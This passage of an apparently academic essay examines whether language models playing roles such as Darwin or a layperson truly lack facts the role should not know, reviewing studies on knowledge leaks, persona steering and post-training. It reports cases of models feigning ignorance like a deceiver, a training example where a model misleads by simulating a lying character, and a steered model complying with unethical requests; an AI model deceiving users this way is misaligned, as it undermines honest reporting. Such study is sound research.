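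| Pupils drop a misconception when a teacher objects | They should lack the right method | The author loses track of the pupil | Training rewards accepting corrections | Pupils in dialogues usually learn |
| Dead figures abstain once the prompt demands a date check | They should abstain without it | The check reminds the author | The prompt now demands abstention | The figure's public image hasn't changed |
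| Characters deny knowing someone, then state facts about them | The facts should be missing | The author forgets the denial | Each question gets a helpful answer | A denial is easy to imitate |
| A cutoff instruction closes only half of the forecasting gap | It should close nearly all of it | Hunches are harder to hide than facts | The model complies mainly in words | An old-fashioned manner needn't change the odds |
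| Darwin's mistakes still register as false | They shouldn't register as false | The author knows better | The assistant knows better | Imitation needs no belief |

The retrieval reading fits the cases worst, at least as a complete account. The forecasts and the probe results are the strongest evidence against it, because they don't depend on what the character says about himself. Neither is conclusive, since both have other possible explanations.

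An example from Marks and colleagues suggests another test. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate an Alice who lies or switch to Bob, who is telling the truth. Marks and colleagues use the example to show that a system can mislead people even if none of its characters lies.

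Indirect questions can distinguish Bob from Alice, because Bob knows nothing about events after 2020, while Alice lacks only the knowledge she has to deny. Models with a prompted cutoff mostly resembled Alice. They failed far more often when a question depended on a later event without mentioning it than when it asked about the event directly. Reasoning models narrowed this gap, which could mean that they simulate either Bob or a more careful Alice. Their forecasts leaked later knowledge at least as much as those of other models, which suggests that they simulate Alice.

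The contrast between children and crowds favours the stereotype reading, as do the digital twins that reproduced a famous result on organ donation instead of matching their human counterparts' answers. But GPT-4 often avoided the well-documented mistake about Maxi when playing a one-year-old. Stereotypes also can't explain why models playing dead figures abstained so much more under a stricter prompt, because the character was the same under both prompts.

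The author and assistant readings are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the model has the fact and something else determines whether the character states it. They differ most when a prompt names a role without mentioning its limits, which an author should apply anyway and an assistant should apply only when told to. Characters showed little ignorance under plain prompts and much more under detailed ones, which favours the assistant reading.

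But many open-weight models behaved like neither obedient assistants nor careful authors, because they repeated speech that their input marked as inaudible to the character. When Zhang asked these models to narrate the scenes, they used the hidden content at a rate 95 to 97 percentage points above the guessing baseline. The rate fell by only 10 to 13 points when they spoke as the character, and only slightly more when they wrote the line as the scene's author.

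### Whether leaks count against simulation

Leakage shows that a character doesn't bound the model's computation. If the model computed only with what the character knows, later knowledge couldn't affect its answers, but it does. This refutes only the retrieval reading. Neither Shanahan and colleagues nor Marks and colleagues claim that a character bounds the whole system.

Defenders of the view can also reply that an author must know a fact to keep a character from knowing it. A writer has to have David's plan in mind to write that Linda is unaware of it. The people who pretended not to know the solution in Battleship relied on the same ability. If they are right, the system's knowledge is not evidence against simulation, and a leak is evidence only that the author wrote the character badly.

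This defence risks explaining too much. When a character says that water boils at 50°C, Marks and colleagues treat the line as compatible with their model whether the author made the error deliberately or by mistake. Only a line that served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message, would count against the model. If every leak can be explained as the author's mistake, leaks can't count against the view, and a role that keeps its limits is little evidence for it.

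The defence can be tested if the slips follow a pattern. A better author should make fewer of them, and the evidence on this is mixed. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked overheard speech, as one would expect of skilled authors. But in Zhang's tests of Qwen3.5 models, the leak rose with size, from 14 percentage points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at nine billion. Perhaps the smallest model understood too little to leak much. Leaks that appeared only when the layout of the scene record changed are harder to explain, because layout should not affect an author's idea of what a character can hear.

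Shanahan and colleagues describe a way to distinguish three kinds of falsehood that could also be used to test whether a role lacks a fact. A model that is making things up gives different answers when the user regenerates its reply, while one with wrong information in its weights gives much the same answer each time. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but asking in different contexts is likely to expose the deception. If a role lacked a fact, its guesses should vary and the fact should not emerge in any context. In many of the roles tested, models revealed the fact under indirect questions, so by this test their ignorance looks more like a deceiver's performance than a gap in knowledge.

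Post-training could also cause leaks when a model really is simulating a role. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability problem that Claude prefers, and tails meant a harmful request that it strongly dislikes. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, although it was writing as the user. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test.

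One proposed explanation is that the Assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes, perhaps including every character it plays. If preferences can spread, so might the Assistant's expertise and its habit of giving correct answers. The model would then really be simulating Darwin, but with some of the Assistant's traits mixed in. The coin test was about preferences, though, so it only indirectly supports this explanation of the leaked facts.

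### How far a role takes a model from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how much a role changes a model's internal state. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. For each role the model played well enough, they averaged the activations over its replies, which gave the role a position in a space of possible characters.

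The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to professional roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and those of all the fully played roles. A model's position on the axis therefore shows roughly how far a role has moved it from its default character.

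Models often remained largely in the Assistant character when given a role close to it. Those told to be a lawyer or a debugger typically took on the work but still called themselves language models. When researchers asked Qwen 3 32B, which was playing an economist, where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. The persistence of the Assistant character may partly explain why expert roles rarely change accuracy much.

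Models stayed close to the Assistant when asked for technical explanations or practical instructions, and moved away from it in emotional conversations or when asked about their own nature. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved the model away from the Assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, though it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

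Because an exam question is also a request for information, asking a model playing Darwin what DNA is may draw it towards its Assistant persona, which can explain DNA. Direct tests of a role's knowledge would then make the role unusually hard to maintain. This is a guess, because Lu and colleagues did not measure what their roles knew. They also did not test reasoning models or leading proprietary models.

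Distance from the Assistant does not imply ignorance either. Many of the 240 questions were about attitudes, such as how the role views people who take credit for others' work. The directions that separated the roles also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest mostly reflects the content and grammar of the reply. So a model's activations could shift far towards the ghost or bard role and still keep most of what the model uses to answer a chemistry question.

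Researchers could use the same method to test the assistant reading, by having a model play a layperson on GPQA while pushing its activations away from the Assistant. If its score fell to a layperson's level, but an equal push did not lower its score when it played an expert, the pull of the Assistant would be a likely cause of the leaks. The expert role is a necessary control because pushing too hard damages a model's output in any role.

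### The same model before and after post-training

If post-training causes the leaks, a model should keep to a role's knowledge limits better before post-training than after. Most existing comparisons concern opinions, variety and style, but they point to a real effect of post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training consistently made models behave less like people, across model families and sizes. The effect was larger in newer models, even though their pretrained versions had become more human-like.

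*SimBench* (2025) found that base models, which have had no post-training, predicted people's answers better than post-trained models on questions that divided opinion, but worse where people agreed. This may help explain the simulated crowds that all knew the melting point of aluminium, since real people's guesses vary widely. But disagreeing about politics is different from not knowing a melting point. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which also compares models before and after post-training, is about opinions too.

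*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) comes closest to a stage-by-stage test. It measured whether models could produce answers in specified proportions, using OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released a version after each training stage. The total variation distance from the target proportions was 0.24 for the base model, and rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In another model, further training on computer code, without instructions, did not cause a similar increase.

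To simulate a crowd, a model needs to adopt each member's knowledge limits, because the members should give different wrong answers. Post-training seems to weaken this ability gradually rather than at one particular stage. However, the base models weren't reliable either. When the early GPT-3 model without post-training simulated a crowd, the answers varied widely but not realistically.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* provides the most relevant evidence on ignorance itself. It compared seven models before and after post-training. For the larger base models, people's remarks in real conversations were about as predictable as the models' own text. After post-training, the models' own text was highly predictable to them, and people's text was much less so. But the paper reports that both kinds of model have difficulty "unknowing" facts, and that base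 models make typical human errors less often than people do. Post-training is therefore probably not the only cause of leaks.

A direct test could give every training stage of OLMo-2 the same roles and questions. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction such as "You are a layperson", so the text would have to establish the role, for example through an interview in which a layperson has already answered several questions. Researchers could then compare the probability of the correct answer with and without the role, which doesn't require the model to follow instructions.

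If the role lowered that probability in the base model but had less effect after each later stage, post-training would be weakening a limit that the simulation once had. If the role made no difference even in the base model, post-training could not be the cause. Testing larger base models would then show whether the problem is a lack of skill at simulation. If they kept to the limits better, the smaller ones were probably poor simulators. If they didn't, the models may never have learned in pretraining to link what a character knows to who the character is.

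Post-training may also help models stay within a role's knowledge limits, as it perhaps did for the proprietary models that rarely leak knowledge the role should lack. It could both help and hurt if training for correct answers makes a model too knowledgeable when it is simply told to play a layperson, while training to follow instructions helps it respect a limit stated in the prompt.

### Whether anything is playing the role

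In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) objects to a strong version of the role-play view, on which talk of a model's beliefs is useful, like talk of Hamlet's beliefs, but never literally true. He argues that role-play normally requires a player. An actor's character sounds distressed because the actor really intends him to. Readers can predict what characters in a novel will do because a real author has worked out how such people behave. If nothing in a language model has beliefs or intentions, the role-play view needs another explanation for why treating the model as if it had them works so well.

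One answer is that the training text accounts for the models' behaviour. Shevlin compares this to a game the Surrealists played in the 1920s, in which each person added to a text after seeing only a fragment of it. The result usually made sense although no single person was its author. He thinks the comparison suits base models, which drift between voices, better than current assistants. These keep a stable character, take in new information and cooperate with others. He suggests that they may count as minimal cognitive agents, with something like beliefs to a limited degree.

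The dispute affects how we should describe a leak. If the model only ever plays roles, nobody behind the Darwin character knows about DNA. There are only characters who would explain it and characters who wouldn't, and a leak is one character's knowledge appearing in another's speech. If Shevlin is right, the model itself may believe, in a limited sense, that DNA is a double helix, and it is pretending not to know this when it plays Darwin. The experiments don't settle the dispute, because on either view the fact can remain in the system and affect the answers.

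Shanahan and colleagues' 2023 paper is about base models. They say it is unclear how far the role-play metaphor still applies after fine-tuning, when the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. Post-trained models played nearly all the roles in these experiments. A model that shows adult knowledge while playing a toddler is therefore weak evidence against the 2023 account. It bears more directly on the persona selection model, which extends to post-trained models.

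Sturgeon and colleagues cite a distinction that the philosopher David Chalmers discussed in 2025, between a model that plays a role and one that has realised it. They designed their comparison of falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted and rejected to capture this difference. By that measure, a model given a system prompt is mostly playing Darwin, because it still represents his mistakes as false. Character training moves the model somewhat closer to realising him. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, comes much closer to realised ignorance of the double helix, because its training data, apart from some stray later text, did not contain the fact. It therefore lacks that knowledge whichever character it plays.
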